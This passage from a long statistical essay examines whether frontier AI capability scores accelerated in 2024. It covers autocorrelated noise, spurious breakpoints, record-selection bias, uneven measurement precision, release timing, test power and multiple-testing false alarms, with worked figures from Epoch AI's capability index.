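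A short record makes the correction even harder. *A sequential method of detecting abrupt changes in the correlation coefficient* (2015) notes that the usual estimate of autocorrelation is more biased in smaller samples. After a straight-line fit, the estimate of φ is too low by roughly (2 + 4φ)/n on average. With twelve releases and a true φ of 0.5, the estimate averages about 0.17, so a correction based on it removes only a small part of the inflation.

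Correcting for autocorrelation can also hide a real change. If an analyst fits one line to a series that bends, the residuals form long runs of the same sign and the estimate of φ goes up. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) treats extra breaks and stronger autocorrelation as competing explanations of the same data, and a dozen releases are rarely enough to tell which is right. It is more honest to simulate a steady trend with several values of φ and state how large φ must be before the break stops being significant.

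Uneven release dates complicate this, because φ could apply per release or per month. Per month is probably more realistic, since two models released a week apart have more in common than two released a year apart. For its December 2025 intervals, Epoch AI resampled individual models at random with replacement, which treats each one as independent evidence. Resampling whole families of related models would preserve the dependence between them, but there are few families to draw from.

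### Random walks and spurious breaks

When φ equals 1, deviations never fade. This would happen if each team improved the best existing model by a random amount, so that a lucky gain became the starting point for everything after it:

score(t) = score(t − 1) + b + shock

This is a random walk with drift, which econometricians call a unit-root or integrated series. The average gain b never changes, but nothing pulls the series back to a fixed line, so it wanders from any straight line in long swings. Adding a hinge to the fitted line can account for much of a swing.

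Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed that searching an integrated series for a break can produce a date near the middle even when there is no break. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved why this happens. Epoch's April 2024 date falls 59% of the way through its record, which would be unsurprising whether the break is real or spurious.

Information criteria don't solve the problem. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, found that BIC selects breaks in an integrated series that has none. With random-walk noise, more data makes the F test worse. The inflation of F for a hinge near the middle grows from 5.8 with 12 releases to about 13 with 24, because a longer walk can have larger swings.

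If the analyst knows that the noise is a random walk, they can test the gains between releases instead of the scores. Each gain is b plus an independent shock, so a slope change becomes a change in the average gain. But this test wastes information if the noise is independent from one release to the next. The average gain over the first seven releases is the seventh score minus the first, divided by six, because the scores in between cancel out. For twelve releases with a possible break at the seventh, comparing average gains therefore uses only the first, seventh and last scores. With independent noise, the variance of the estimated slope change is 1.8 times that from a hinge fitted to all twelve scores, and this ratio grows with the length of the record.

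The right test therefore depends on the type of noise. But tests for the type of noise depend on whether the trend has a break, because an unmodelled break makes ordinary noise look like a random walk. Kejriwal and Lopez (2011), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, call this a circular testing problem. They also point out that one can regard a random walk as a series with a permanent shock in every period, so a random walk and a trend with breaks differ mainly in how often lasting changes happen.

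### Testing a trend when the type of noise is unknown

Two widely used methods avoid having to decide first. Perron and Yabu (2005), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, estimate the persistence and then remove it:

1. Fit a trend with a break at a candidate date, and estimate from the residuals how strongly each deviation depends on the one before.
2. Correct the estimate for its small-sample bias. If it is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1.
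3. Subtract that multiple of the previous score from each score, do the same to the trend terms, and refit. The remaining errors should be close to independent.
4. Calculate a test statistic W for the break, and repeat the process for the other candidate dates.
5. Average exp(W/2) over all the dates and take the logarithm.

This averaging gives the most weight to the dates with the strongest evidence without relying on the single largest value. Its main advantage here is that the critical value is nearly the same for ordinary and random-walk noise. Rounding up to 1 in step 2 makes the procedure work near the boundary, where ordinary estimates of persistence are unreliable.

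Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, instead run both tests, one that looks for a slope change in the scores and one that looks for it in the gains. They take the largest statistic from each test over the candidate dates, then combine the two in a weighted average that favors the test better suited to the noise in the data. A scaling factor gives the combined statistic the same critical value for either kind of noise. Casini and Perron judge the Perron–Yabu test to have greater power overall.

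Kejriwal and Lopez applied both tests to economic output per person in 19 countries, with 137 annual observations for each. Even with that many observations, they allowed at most two breaks per country. They first tested for a change in slope while allowing the level to shift, so that a level shift alone would not count as unstable growth. They tested for a level shift only if the slope was stable.

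A frontier series is much shorter than these methods need. The Perron–Yabu test treats a persistence estimate as 1 if it is within about 1/√n of 1. With 137 observations that covers estimates above 0.91, but with twelve releases it covers everything above 0.71. Estimates of 0.70 and 0.72 would therefore lead to different treatments of the same twelve-release record, although the error in the estimate is far larger than the gap between them. The tests are still useful for checking whether a result depends on an assumption about noise that the record is too short to verify, as it does when a break is significant in the scores but not in the gains.

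### How a record rises with the number of attempts

A frontier series has another bias that would exist even if every error were independent. Suppose two equally able models take the same tests and the analyst keeps the higher score. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. For independent normal errors the gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13, standard deviations, so the expected record is 0.56 standard deviations above the models' true level. With more models, the excess grows:

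| Equally able models | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true level | In points, if the standard deviation is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Going from two contenders to ten raises the expected record by about 2 points even if the models are no better. The number of contenders has grown in practice. In Epoch's December 2025 table, GPT-4 is the only model released in 2023 that beat the existing record or came within 3 points of it. At least 15 models did so in 2025.

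More frequent releases produce a false slope change only if the release rate keeps increasing. While capability is rising, only recent models compete for the record, so a constant release rate keeps the record's excess over the underlying trend roughly constant. A single increase in the rate shifts the level of the frontier series, while continued increases make its slope steeper for a while. The steepening fades because each doubling in the number of models adds less than the last.

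The bias is probably too small to explain the acceleration that Epoch reported for 2024. Going from two contenders to ten over two years adds about 1 point a year, whereas Epoch's fitted pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Noise would have to be several times larger than 2 points for extra attempts alone to nearly double the slope. The table also overstates the effect for models that share errors. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so ten models with a correlation of 0.5 gain 1.09 standard deviations instead of 1.54.

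Keeping only records can also delay the discovery of an outlier. In the first table of invented scores, release 8 showed that release 7 was an outlier, but a frontier series leaves out release 8 because it is not a record. The analyst sees 110, then 115, then 116 at release 9, and takes longer to learn that the jump was temporary.

The alternative series Epoch AI tested in April 2026 solve only part of this problem. Including only flagship models limits the number of attempts, but developers may also release flagships more often than before. Drawing a line between records does not remove the upward bias in the records.

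Significance tests need particular care on daily series, which turn a few records into hundreds of highly dependent values. Copying each of the twelve scores in the earlier example 100 times would raise the BIC difference in favor of the hinge from 1.2 to about 599 without adding any information. Epoch compared its candidate curves mainly by how well they predicted later scores. When it checked their ranking on daily series, it dropped blocks of consecutive days rather than single days.

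An analyst can account for the bias in a break test by simulating every release under a steady trend, including those that set no record, and taking the running maximum before fitting the hinge. The simulated records then contain the same excess as the real ones.

### Scores of unequal precision

Some scores are much more certain than others. Epoch's December 2025 interval for GPT-4 (March 2023) runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a width of 18.1 points. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width of 6.8 points. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, an early frontier point from January 2022, is 33 points wide, larger than the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

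Time horizon estimates show the opposite pattern and are least certain for the newest models. The upper limit of the interval for GPT-4 is about 4 times the lower limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11.

Capability estimates are more precise for some models than for others, partly because the index uses a logistic curve to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of one percentage point moves the estimated capability by 0.4 ECI points when the model scores 50%, but by 2.1 points when it scores 95%. A precise estimate therefore requires enough benchmarks of about the right difficulty for the model, and saturated benchmarks make the estimate noisier.

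Ordinary least squares gives every score the same weight, and the F test uses one noise estimate for the whole record. Casini and Perron warn that tests for a change in the trend can be severely distorted when the error variance changes. Suppose an analyst fits one line to four early scores with a noise standard deviation of 5 points, and another to twelve later scores with a standard deviation of 2. The pooled noise estimate is about 2.7, so the test understates the uncertainty of the early slope by almost half and raises too many false alarms. If the larger group were the noisier one, the test would tend to miss real changes. The early part of the ECI record is both sparse and noisy, so false alarms are the greater concern.

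Weighted least squares deals with this by minimising

Σ (score − trend)² / (s² + v)

Here s is the measurement error of each score and v is the variance of models' true capabilities around the trend. Including v matters because even a perfectly measured model can be unusually good or bad for its date. If the two published intervals are 90% intervals and the errors are normal, s is about 5.5 points for GPT-4 and 2.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. With measurement error alone, GPT-4 would get about one-seventh of Gemini 3 Pro's weight. If true capabilities also vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-4 would get about a quarter.

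The published intervals also need interpretation before they can be used as weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they are the fixed reference points of the scale. Treating the blanks as zero error and leaving out v would force the trend through both models. Many intervals are lopsided. GPT-4's extends 11 points below its score but only 7 above, so a single standard deviation describes it poorly. Epoch fitted its curves without weights.

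### Scores that change after release

The index also violates the assumption that measurements are fixed. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In the earlier example, if later results show that benchmark Y is 3 points easier than it seemed, model R loses 3 points, and so does any other model whose score is based on Y.

Epoch AI's December 2025 table gave GPT-4 a score of 125.80, with an interval 18.1 points wide. A refit in 2026 raised the score to 126.19 and narrowed the interval to 9.3 points. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also rose, by 0.4 and 0.5 points, while Claude 3 Opus's score hardly changed.

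Those revisions are small, but the list of records also changed. The December table dates Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024 with a score of 132.32, which kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the frontier when it came out that June. In the later table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets a record, followed by a September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changes to records dated only weeks after the reported break can affect both the date and the size of the estimated slope change.

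Joint fitting also causes models to share measurement errors, and the effect depends on which models share them. An error common to all models moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual time horizons. If two scores are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their difference is as uncertain as either score alone. With independent errors, the difference would be 41% more uncertain.

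An error that affects only the later models is more harmful, because it can look exactly like a level shift or a slope change. Testing more models on the same benchmarks won't average it out. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well, so the recent end of the scale is the most open to revision. Tom Cunningham of METR raises a similar concern about METR's data. Most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

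Generalised least squares can handle shared errors if the analyst knows the correlation between every pair of scores. It is usually easier to resample the benchmark results, then refit the index, rebuild the frontier and search for a break again, so that an error in one benchmark affects every model tested on it. An analyst who keeps a dated copy of each published table can also check whether a break was visible in the scores available at the time or appeared only after a revision.

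### Release dates that developers choose

Trend fits place each model at its release date, but a developer may finish a model months earlier. If the delay is always the same, the whole line moves to the right and its slope stays the same. A changing delay does affect the slope. If capability grows at b points a year by the date of completion, and the delay grows by r months for each month of development, the slope by release date is

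b/(1 + r)

If delays shrink from eight months to two over 24 months of development, r is −6/24, or −0.25, and progress seems a third faster than it is. Once delays stop shrinking, the measured slope returns to b, which looks like a slowdown. If delays instead grow from two months to eight over the same period, the measured slope is 20% too low, which could hide a real acceleration.

The December table also mixes different kinds of date. Its first three frontier points, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, are labelled "Unreleased", so their dates can only mark an announcement or a publication. Later points are dated by when the models became available to customers.

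Random variation in the delay has another effect. Ordinary regression assumes that the dates are exact and that only the scores contain errors. Errors in the dates flatten the fitted slope, on average by a factor of

V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true dates and E is the variance of the errors in them. If the errors have a standard deviation of two months, releases spread evenly over four years lose only 2% of their slope, but releases spread over one year lose 25%. The short stretch after a recent break is affected most, so this error tends to hide an acceleration. Errors-in-variables regression corrects for it, but the analyst needs an estimate of E from outside the record, and developers seldom say when they finished a model.

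Developers also decide which models to release. Suppose a developer that used to release every model starts withholding any that score below the trend. If errors are normally distributed, the average published score rises by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a level shift of 1.6 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. Withholding the strongest models lowers published scores instead. The frontier stays flat until a developer releases a better model, and then it jumps.

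Selective publication of scores can especially distort the newest points. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch's own evaluations, which have a consistent set-up, with results from outside sources, which do not. If a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its new model does well, the model's index score will be too high until other people test it more widely. This bias in the last one or two scores looks like the start of an acceleration, but later revisions would remove it.

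An analyst can check the effect of timing by moving the dates within plausible limits and running the test again. Shrinking delays alone would double the measured slope only if r were −0.5. Keeping r there for the 19 months from April 2024 to the release of Gemini 3 Pro would have required developers to cut their delays by 19 months, so changes in timing could explain at most part of a near-doubling that lasted that long.

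## How often do small samples produce false alarms and missed changes?

Even after correcting for all four violations, there would be very few releases to analyze. A handful of scores gives a poor estimate of a growth rate, even when the noise meets the usual statistical assumptions. A test on a short record therefore tends to miss real changes, and loosening it enough to catch them also produces false alarms from noise.

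### The error in a slope

Least squares estimates the slope of a trend as

b = Σ(t − t̄)·y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is a score, t is its date and t̄ is the average date. The slope is thus a weighted sum of the scores, and the scores furthest from the middle of the period have the largest weights. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². Its square root is the standard error:

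SE = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Suppose quarterly releases scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 2 index points. The standard error of the estimated slope is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances between the release dates and their average. Four releases lie 0.125 and 0.375 years on either side of their average date, so the sum is 0.3125 and the standard error is 2/0.56, or about 3.6 points a year. For eight releases, the sum is 2.625 and the standard error is about 1.2 points a year.

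Suppose the pace rises from 8 to 16 points a year. After four releases, the rise equals 2.2 standard errors, and a two-sided 5% test detects it 61% of the time. After eight releases, it equals 6.5 standard errors, and the test almost never misses it. For a starting pace of 8 points a year, the last column below gives the smallest slope ratio that the test detects 80% of the time.

| Quarterly releases after the break | Standard error, points a year | Slope ratio detected 80% of the time |
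| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

A speed-up of 30% would take eleven quarterly releases to detect with the same power, which is more than two and a half years.

Waiting longer reduces the standard error of the slope much more than adding releases does. Four releases over nine months give a standard error of 3.6. Eight releases over the same nine months lower it only to 2.9, because the precision of a slope estimate depends mostly on the time between early and late scores. Eight releases at the normal pace lower it to 1.2. Persistence removes some of this benefit. If half of each deviation carries over to the next release, the standard error for those eight releases is about 1.6.

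These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows the old pace, the break date and the amount of noise. For example, suppose an analyst fits a hinge to twelve quarterly releases, and the pace doubles at the eighth. If the analyst specified the break date in advance but has to estimate everything else, a 5% test detects the doubling about 68% of the time. If the analyst searches for the date, the F statistic has to reach about 9.9 instead of 5.1 to be significant, and the detection rate falls to about 40%.

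Epoch AI's first four record scores for reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025, rise by 15.6 points a year. If we assume a scatter of 2 points, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 24. Estimating the scatter from the same four scores leaves only two degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to between 3 and 28. The estimated rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch now reports for reasoning models, but the wider interval also includes the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

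A finding of no change therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the power. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of claims that models have improved themselves, requires this for any comparison that finds no difference. It calculates that detecting one difference seen in its pilot, between shares of 42% and 54%, with 80% power requires about 249 events in each group. Epoch AI gives a similar caution about WeirdML, the only one of four metrics on which it found no acceleration in April 2026. WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models, so the earlier pace of improvement is very uncertain.

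### The Rosetta Stone simulation

Ho and colleagues tested a break detector on synthetic data, for which they set the date and size of every change themselves. They generated each model's capability from a trend with one bend:

before the break: C = C₀ + ΔC·t + noise

after the break: C = C₀ + ΔC·t* + N·ΔC·(t − t*)

ΔC is the old pace, t* is the break date and N is the acceleration factor. The second line is printed without a noise term, probably by mistake, since the text describes noise throughout. The example settings spread 600 models at random over 2020 to 2030. Capability rises by 3.5 units in total at the old pace, and the break comes at the start of 2027. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.05 units is roughly 1.2 ECI points.

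The synthetic data also include 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are dropped as uninformative. The detector has only the remaining scores, from which it estimates the models' capabilities. It then focuses on the frontier models and fits a piecewise line with one break, searching for the break date. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

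The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, and noise from half to four times a baseline level. Either all models or only 25% of them accelerate. The appendix describes a different design, with accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a narrow scenario in which 10% of models accelerate. It also varies the amount of data, from 40 to 120 models and from 2 to 10 benchmarks a year.

With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the detector found a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection speed. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did.

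Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on data with no acceleration. It still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They do not report which conditions produced the lowest and highest rates.

The false alarms may also explain why the size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the detector found it, a result that surprised Ho and colleagues. Shortly after a break, the new slope is estimated from very few records, so noise alone can push the ratio over the threshold whether the true acceleration is twofold or eightfold. Some of the quick detections could be false alarms that happened to occur soon after a real break.

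Real frontier data are much sparser than the synthetic data. With the example settings, about one synthetic model in five would set a record, or 11 a year, and if the pace doubled, there would be about five records in the first three months. The real index had 17 frontier points in four years, or about one a quarter. At that rate, five records would take more than a year to collect, instead of three months.

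The simulated noise is also easier to deal with because it is independent from model to model and normally distributed, so extreme values are rare. When Ho and colleagues checked the residuals of the real data, one test did not reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but three others did. A short record is very sensitive to outliers. If the last of four quarterly releases scores 3 points too high, the estimated slope rises by 3.6 points a year.

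Ho and colleagues call their detection method "ad hoc" and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look. They suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing might do better. Epoch AI's summary for general readers says that the method reliably detects a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but it leaves out that the method also raises an alarm 38% of the time when there has been no speed-up. A detector with such a high false-alarm rate will often seem quick to detect real speed-ups.

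### Choosing a threshold

The table shows that, in the quarterly example, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed changes. Here the analyst knows that the old pace was 8 points a year and estimates the new pace from the releases after a date fixed in advance.

| Slope ratio needed for an alarm | False alarms, 4 releases | Doublings detected, 4 releases | False alarms, 8 releases | Doublings detected, 8 releases |
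| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 29% | 95% | 5% | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 87% | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 1.75 | 5% | 71% | under 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |

With four releases, no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed changes low. With eight, a threshold of 1.5 almost eliminates both. But a threshold of 2 misses half of all true doublings however many releases there are, because an estimate of a doubling is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. Ho and colleagues used that threshold on the real index and got a ratio of 1.95, which was too low to count as an acceleration.

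A fixed cutoff for the slope ratio also doesn't account for how precisely the analyst has measured the ratio. If the true pace is a steady 8 points a year, the estimated pace exceeds 16 about 1% of the time with four releases, 8% with three and 24% with two. A search that allows breaks close to the end of the record therefore has many chances to find a large ratio there. The t and F statistics avoid this problem by comparing the change with its estimated error, so a steep slope through two or three releases counts for less.

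The old pace, which is the ratio's denominator, is uncertain too. If it also comes from just four releases, a true pace of 8 will be estimated at below 5 about one time in five. An unchanged pace of 8 will then look like a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.6.

When a short record does produce an alarm, the estimated speed-up is usually too large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that studies with low power overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose the true pace rises from 8 to 12 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.5. With four releases and a threshold of 2, the alarm goes off only 13% of the time, and the estimated ratio in those cases averages 2.2, because only estimates that noise has pushed upward exceed the threshold.

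### The chance that an alarm is real

Someone who has just seen an alarm wants to know the chance that it is real, which depends on how common real accelerations are as well as on the false-alarm rate. Bayes's rule gives

P(real | alarm) = power × prior / [power × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior)]

If the prior probability of an acceleration is 10%, and a detector has 90% power and the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues measured, then only about 21% of its alarms are real. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an acceleration, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods, for a total of 432 alarms. The 90% power is an assumption, because Ho and colleagues report how long detection takes but not how often it succeeds.

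The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 568 periods without an alarm, 10 contain an acceleration that the detector missed, so without an alarm the probability of an acceleration falls from 10% to a little under 2%.

Ho and colleagues report false-alarm rates from 14% to 54%. The chance that an alarm is real would be 42% at the low end of that range and 16% at the high end. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would be 67%. Reducing false alarms can be worth a large loss of power. In the quarterly example with four releases, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 cuts the share of doublings detected from 87% to 50%, but raises the chance that an alarm is real from 42% to 81%.

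The low threshold suits an alarm that only prompts someone to gather more data. If the alarm triggers expensive safety measures, the higher threshold makes more sense, unless missing an acceleration would do more harm than acting on a false alarm.

The prior is partly a matter of judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* proposes starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating them on the data. An alarm from the detector above multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 0.9/0.38, or about 2.4, which would raise this commenter's probability from 20% to 37%. The prior and the false-alarm rate must also refer to the same length of time. A 10% chance of an acceleration in a given year, for example, shouldn't be combined directly with a false-alarm rate per quarter.

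### More analyses, more false alarms

All these figures are for one analysis of one series. If an analyst runs m independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m

If someone tests four metrics, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. At the 38% rate from the simulation, it is 85%. Someone who also tries three start dates and two definitions of the frontier runs 24 analyses, and at 5% each the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%.

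The tests are not independent, because most metrics score many of the same models and records with different start dates overlap. The true chance of at least one false alarm is therefore below 71%, but still well above 5%. The overlap also makes agreement among metrics less convincing, because one unusually good model can raise several of them at once.

Changing the start date changes the estimate of the old pace, and an analyst who keeps the start date with the largest slope ratio tends to select a record in which noise made the old pace look slow. Similarly, trying several break dates and keeping the one with the largest ratio tends to select a date at which noise made the new pace look fast, so a test that searches for the break date needs a higher critical value.

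The choice of success rate can also affect how far a model appears to be from the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd checked several metrics and found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, though well within the confidence interval. At an 80% success rate, it was on the trend or only slightly off it.

Estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic vary with which models are included and how the break is drawn. They use the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of the index with internal benchmarks added. According to Mowshowitz, including more unreleased models raised the slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Globaia's account of METR's assessment. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at the Claude Mythos models and got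 1.63, then 1.69 after starting the faster trend ten weeks later. Each choice has a reason behind it, and all these ratios are above 1, but a rule with a threshold of 1.5 or 1.8 would raise an alarm on some versions and not on others.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5% across 24 tests, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.2%. The correction works no matter how the tests overlap, but it makes changes harder to detect in short records. With four quarterly releases, the smallest rise in pace that the test detects 80% of the time goes from 10 points a year to 14, so the pace in the quarterly example would have to rise from 8 points a year to 22.

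In April 2026, Epoch AI limited its choices in a different way. Its combinations of data series, error calculations and forecast horizons produced 30 rankings of eight candidate curves for each metric. It chose the six-month horizon as its main measure in advance, which left six rankings per metric, and checked that its conclusions held across all the ways of building the series. This guards against picking a favourable version but does not give a false-alarm rate.

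### Resampling the record

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original, usually by picking releases at random with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each. It doesn't need a formula for the error, so it can cover complicated steps such as the selection of records. It works poorly with very few points. If there are twelve releases and four come after the break, about 10% of the resampled datasets contain fewer than two different releases from after the break, so the new slope can't be estimated. Another 34% contain exactly two, and the new slope is just the slope of the line between them.

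Using a related method, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly removed a random 20% of METR's frontier points and searched again for the break. The middle half of the resulting dates fell within about two and a half months in early 2024, but the middle 90% ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Even this range is probably too narrow, because each search kept 80% of the original points. For a smooth estimate such as a slope, the spread of results from this method is only about half the true standard error.

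Epoch AI also dropped observations to see whether its ranking of curves changed. A curve joined the set of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. In a series of 20 points or fewer, one such win is enough. Epoch says this is an approximate technique, not a formal test.

None of these methods measures the false-alarm rate, which is how often a steady trend would produce such a break by chance. They can show that a break doesn't depend on one or two releases. But if noise produced a bend in the original record, most of the resampled records will have the same bend.

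### Simulating a record with no break

To measure false alarms, an analyst has to repeat the analysis on records that contain no break. A permutation test creates such records by shuffling the data. Ho and colleagues used one for a different question, whether models score higher on benchmarks that developers report publicly, and found a difference of 0.12 capability units. For each reference benchmark they tried, they split the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times. The random splits produced differences this large often enough that the p-values averaged 0.22. Their acceleration detector had no equivalent check.

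Shuffling the residuals around a trend works only if they are interchangeable, and persistence and unequal precision both violate this condition. Simulation is more flexible because it can include those features:

1. Fit a steady trend, and choose plausible values for the scatter, the persistence and the measurement errors.
2. Generate a capability for every model at its actual release date, including models that set no record, and then generate scores on the benchmarks each model really took.
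3. Fit the index, select the frontier and run every analysis that might appear in the final report, keeping the largest test statistic.
4. Repeat this at least a thousand times, and set the threshold that only 5% of the steady records exceed.
5. Add a real acceleration to the simulated trend and repeat, to find the power and the detection delay at that threshold.

The third step includes every metric, start date and break date, so the threshold accounts for all of them and for their overlap. It is usually less strict than a Bonferroni threshold. With a thousand repetitions, a 5% false-alarm rate can be estimated to within about 1.4 percentage points.

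The first step is the weak point, because a short record gives only a rough estimate of the scatter. If twelve releases around a straight line have an estimated scatter of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true scatter runs from about 1.4 to 3.5. Suppose an analyst simulates with a scatter of 2 points and finds that, for four releases after a known date, a slope ratio of 1.74 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true scatter is 3.5 points, the rate is about 17%. Using an F statistic instead of a ratio reduces this problem, because F adjusts to the noise in each record. But it doesn't account for persistence, which a dozen releases also measure poorly.

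A method from the 2026 paper *Phantom Gains* could improve these inputs. *Phantom Gains* compared a frozen model, which could not have improved, with itself in twenty independent comparisons, then judged claimed gains against the largest change it found. Evaluators could likewise test one AI model many times to measure how much its score varies by chance. Repeated testing would not measure the rest of the scatter, which comes from differences between the models that developers build and choose to release.

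*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) improves the index's uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian fit can produce many sets of scores consistent with the benchmark results, so an analyst can search for a break in each set and see how much measurement error affects the break's date and the slope ratio. These sets are all based on the same releases, though, so the false-alarm rate still has to be estimated from simulated steady trends.

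Choosing the metric, dates, model list and threshold in advance prevents the analyst from choosing among results later. It also makes the simulation easier, because the procedure to repeat is fixed. But it adds no data, and if the analyst has already seen the 2024 scores, only later releases provide an independent test. A rule that needs four new quarterly releases gives its first result a year later, and in the running example it would still miss a real doubling 39% of the time at the 5% level.

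## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and was the change a break or a curve?

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, at least in coding and mathematics, which dominate the tests that go back far enough to show a trend. The statistical evidence was modest when Epoch AI reported the speed-up in December 2025, but models released in 2026 have made it much stronger. It is less clear whether the change was a bend in early 2024, a jump to a faster trend when reasoning models arrived that September, or a gradual acceleration, because all three fit the data fairly well.

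### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI searched for a break in the 17 frontier scores set between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out roughly the first and last tenth of the releases. The best fit, two straight lines joined at the break, changed slope on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

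| Criterion | Line | Hinge | Advantage of the hinge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 5.2 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 3.4 |

These figures are enough to work out the F statistic. The hinge has two more parameters than the line, which adds 4 to its AIC, yet its AIC is 5.2 lower. It must therefore lower n·ln(RSS/n) by 9.2. With 17 scores, the line's RSS is e^(9.2/17), or 1.72, times the hinge's, so

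F = (1.72 − 1) × (17 − 3) ≈ 10

on 1 and 14 degrees of freedom. If Epoch had named the date in advance, a steady trend with independent noise would give an F this large about 0.7% of the time. But Epoch searched for the date. With the actual release dates and Epoch's search range, the bound for a searched hinge raises the figure to about 4%.

The small-sample correction also weakens the result. With the noise variance counted as a parameter, AICc adds 1.8 to the line's score and 5.5 to the hinge's, which shrinks the hinge's advantage from 5.2 to about 1.6. Epoch converted the AIC advantage into an evidence ratio of 13.5. The same conversion with AICc gives 2.2. Epoch also calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the BIC scores. This counts as "positive" evidence in the Kass and Raftery guidelines, reproduced in *Bayesian framework*, where "positive" covers factors from 3 to 20 and "strong" starts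 at 20.

The December result barely passed a 5% test, and only on the assumption that the errors were independent and equally variable. The critical value for this search is about 9.4, so the result is not significant if anything inflated F by more than about 7%. Persistence in the errors can easily inflate it that much. In the earlier twelve-release example, a φ of 0.3 inflated F by a factor of 1.8. The deviations from Epoch's hinge have an estimated φ of 0.23, and the true value is probably higher because short records bias the estimate downward.

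Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The hinge beat the line on AIC in 90% of the resampled records and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

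The speed-up could therefore have been mild or threefold, and the interval for its date covers 17 months.

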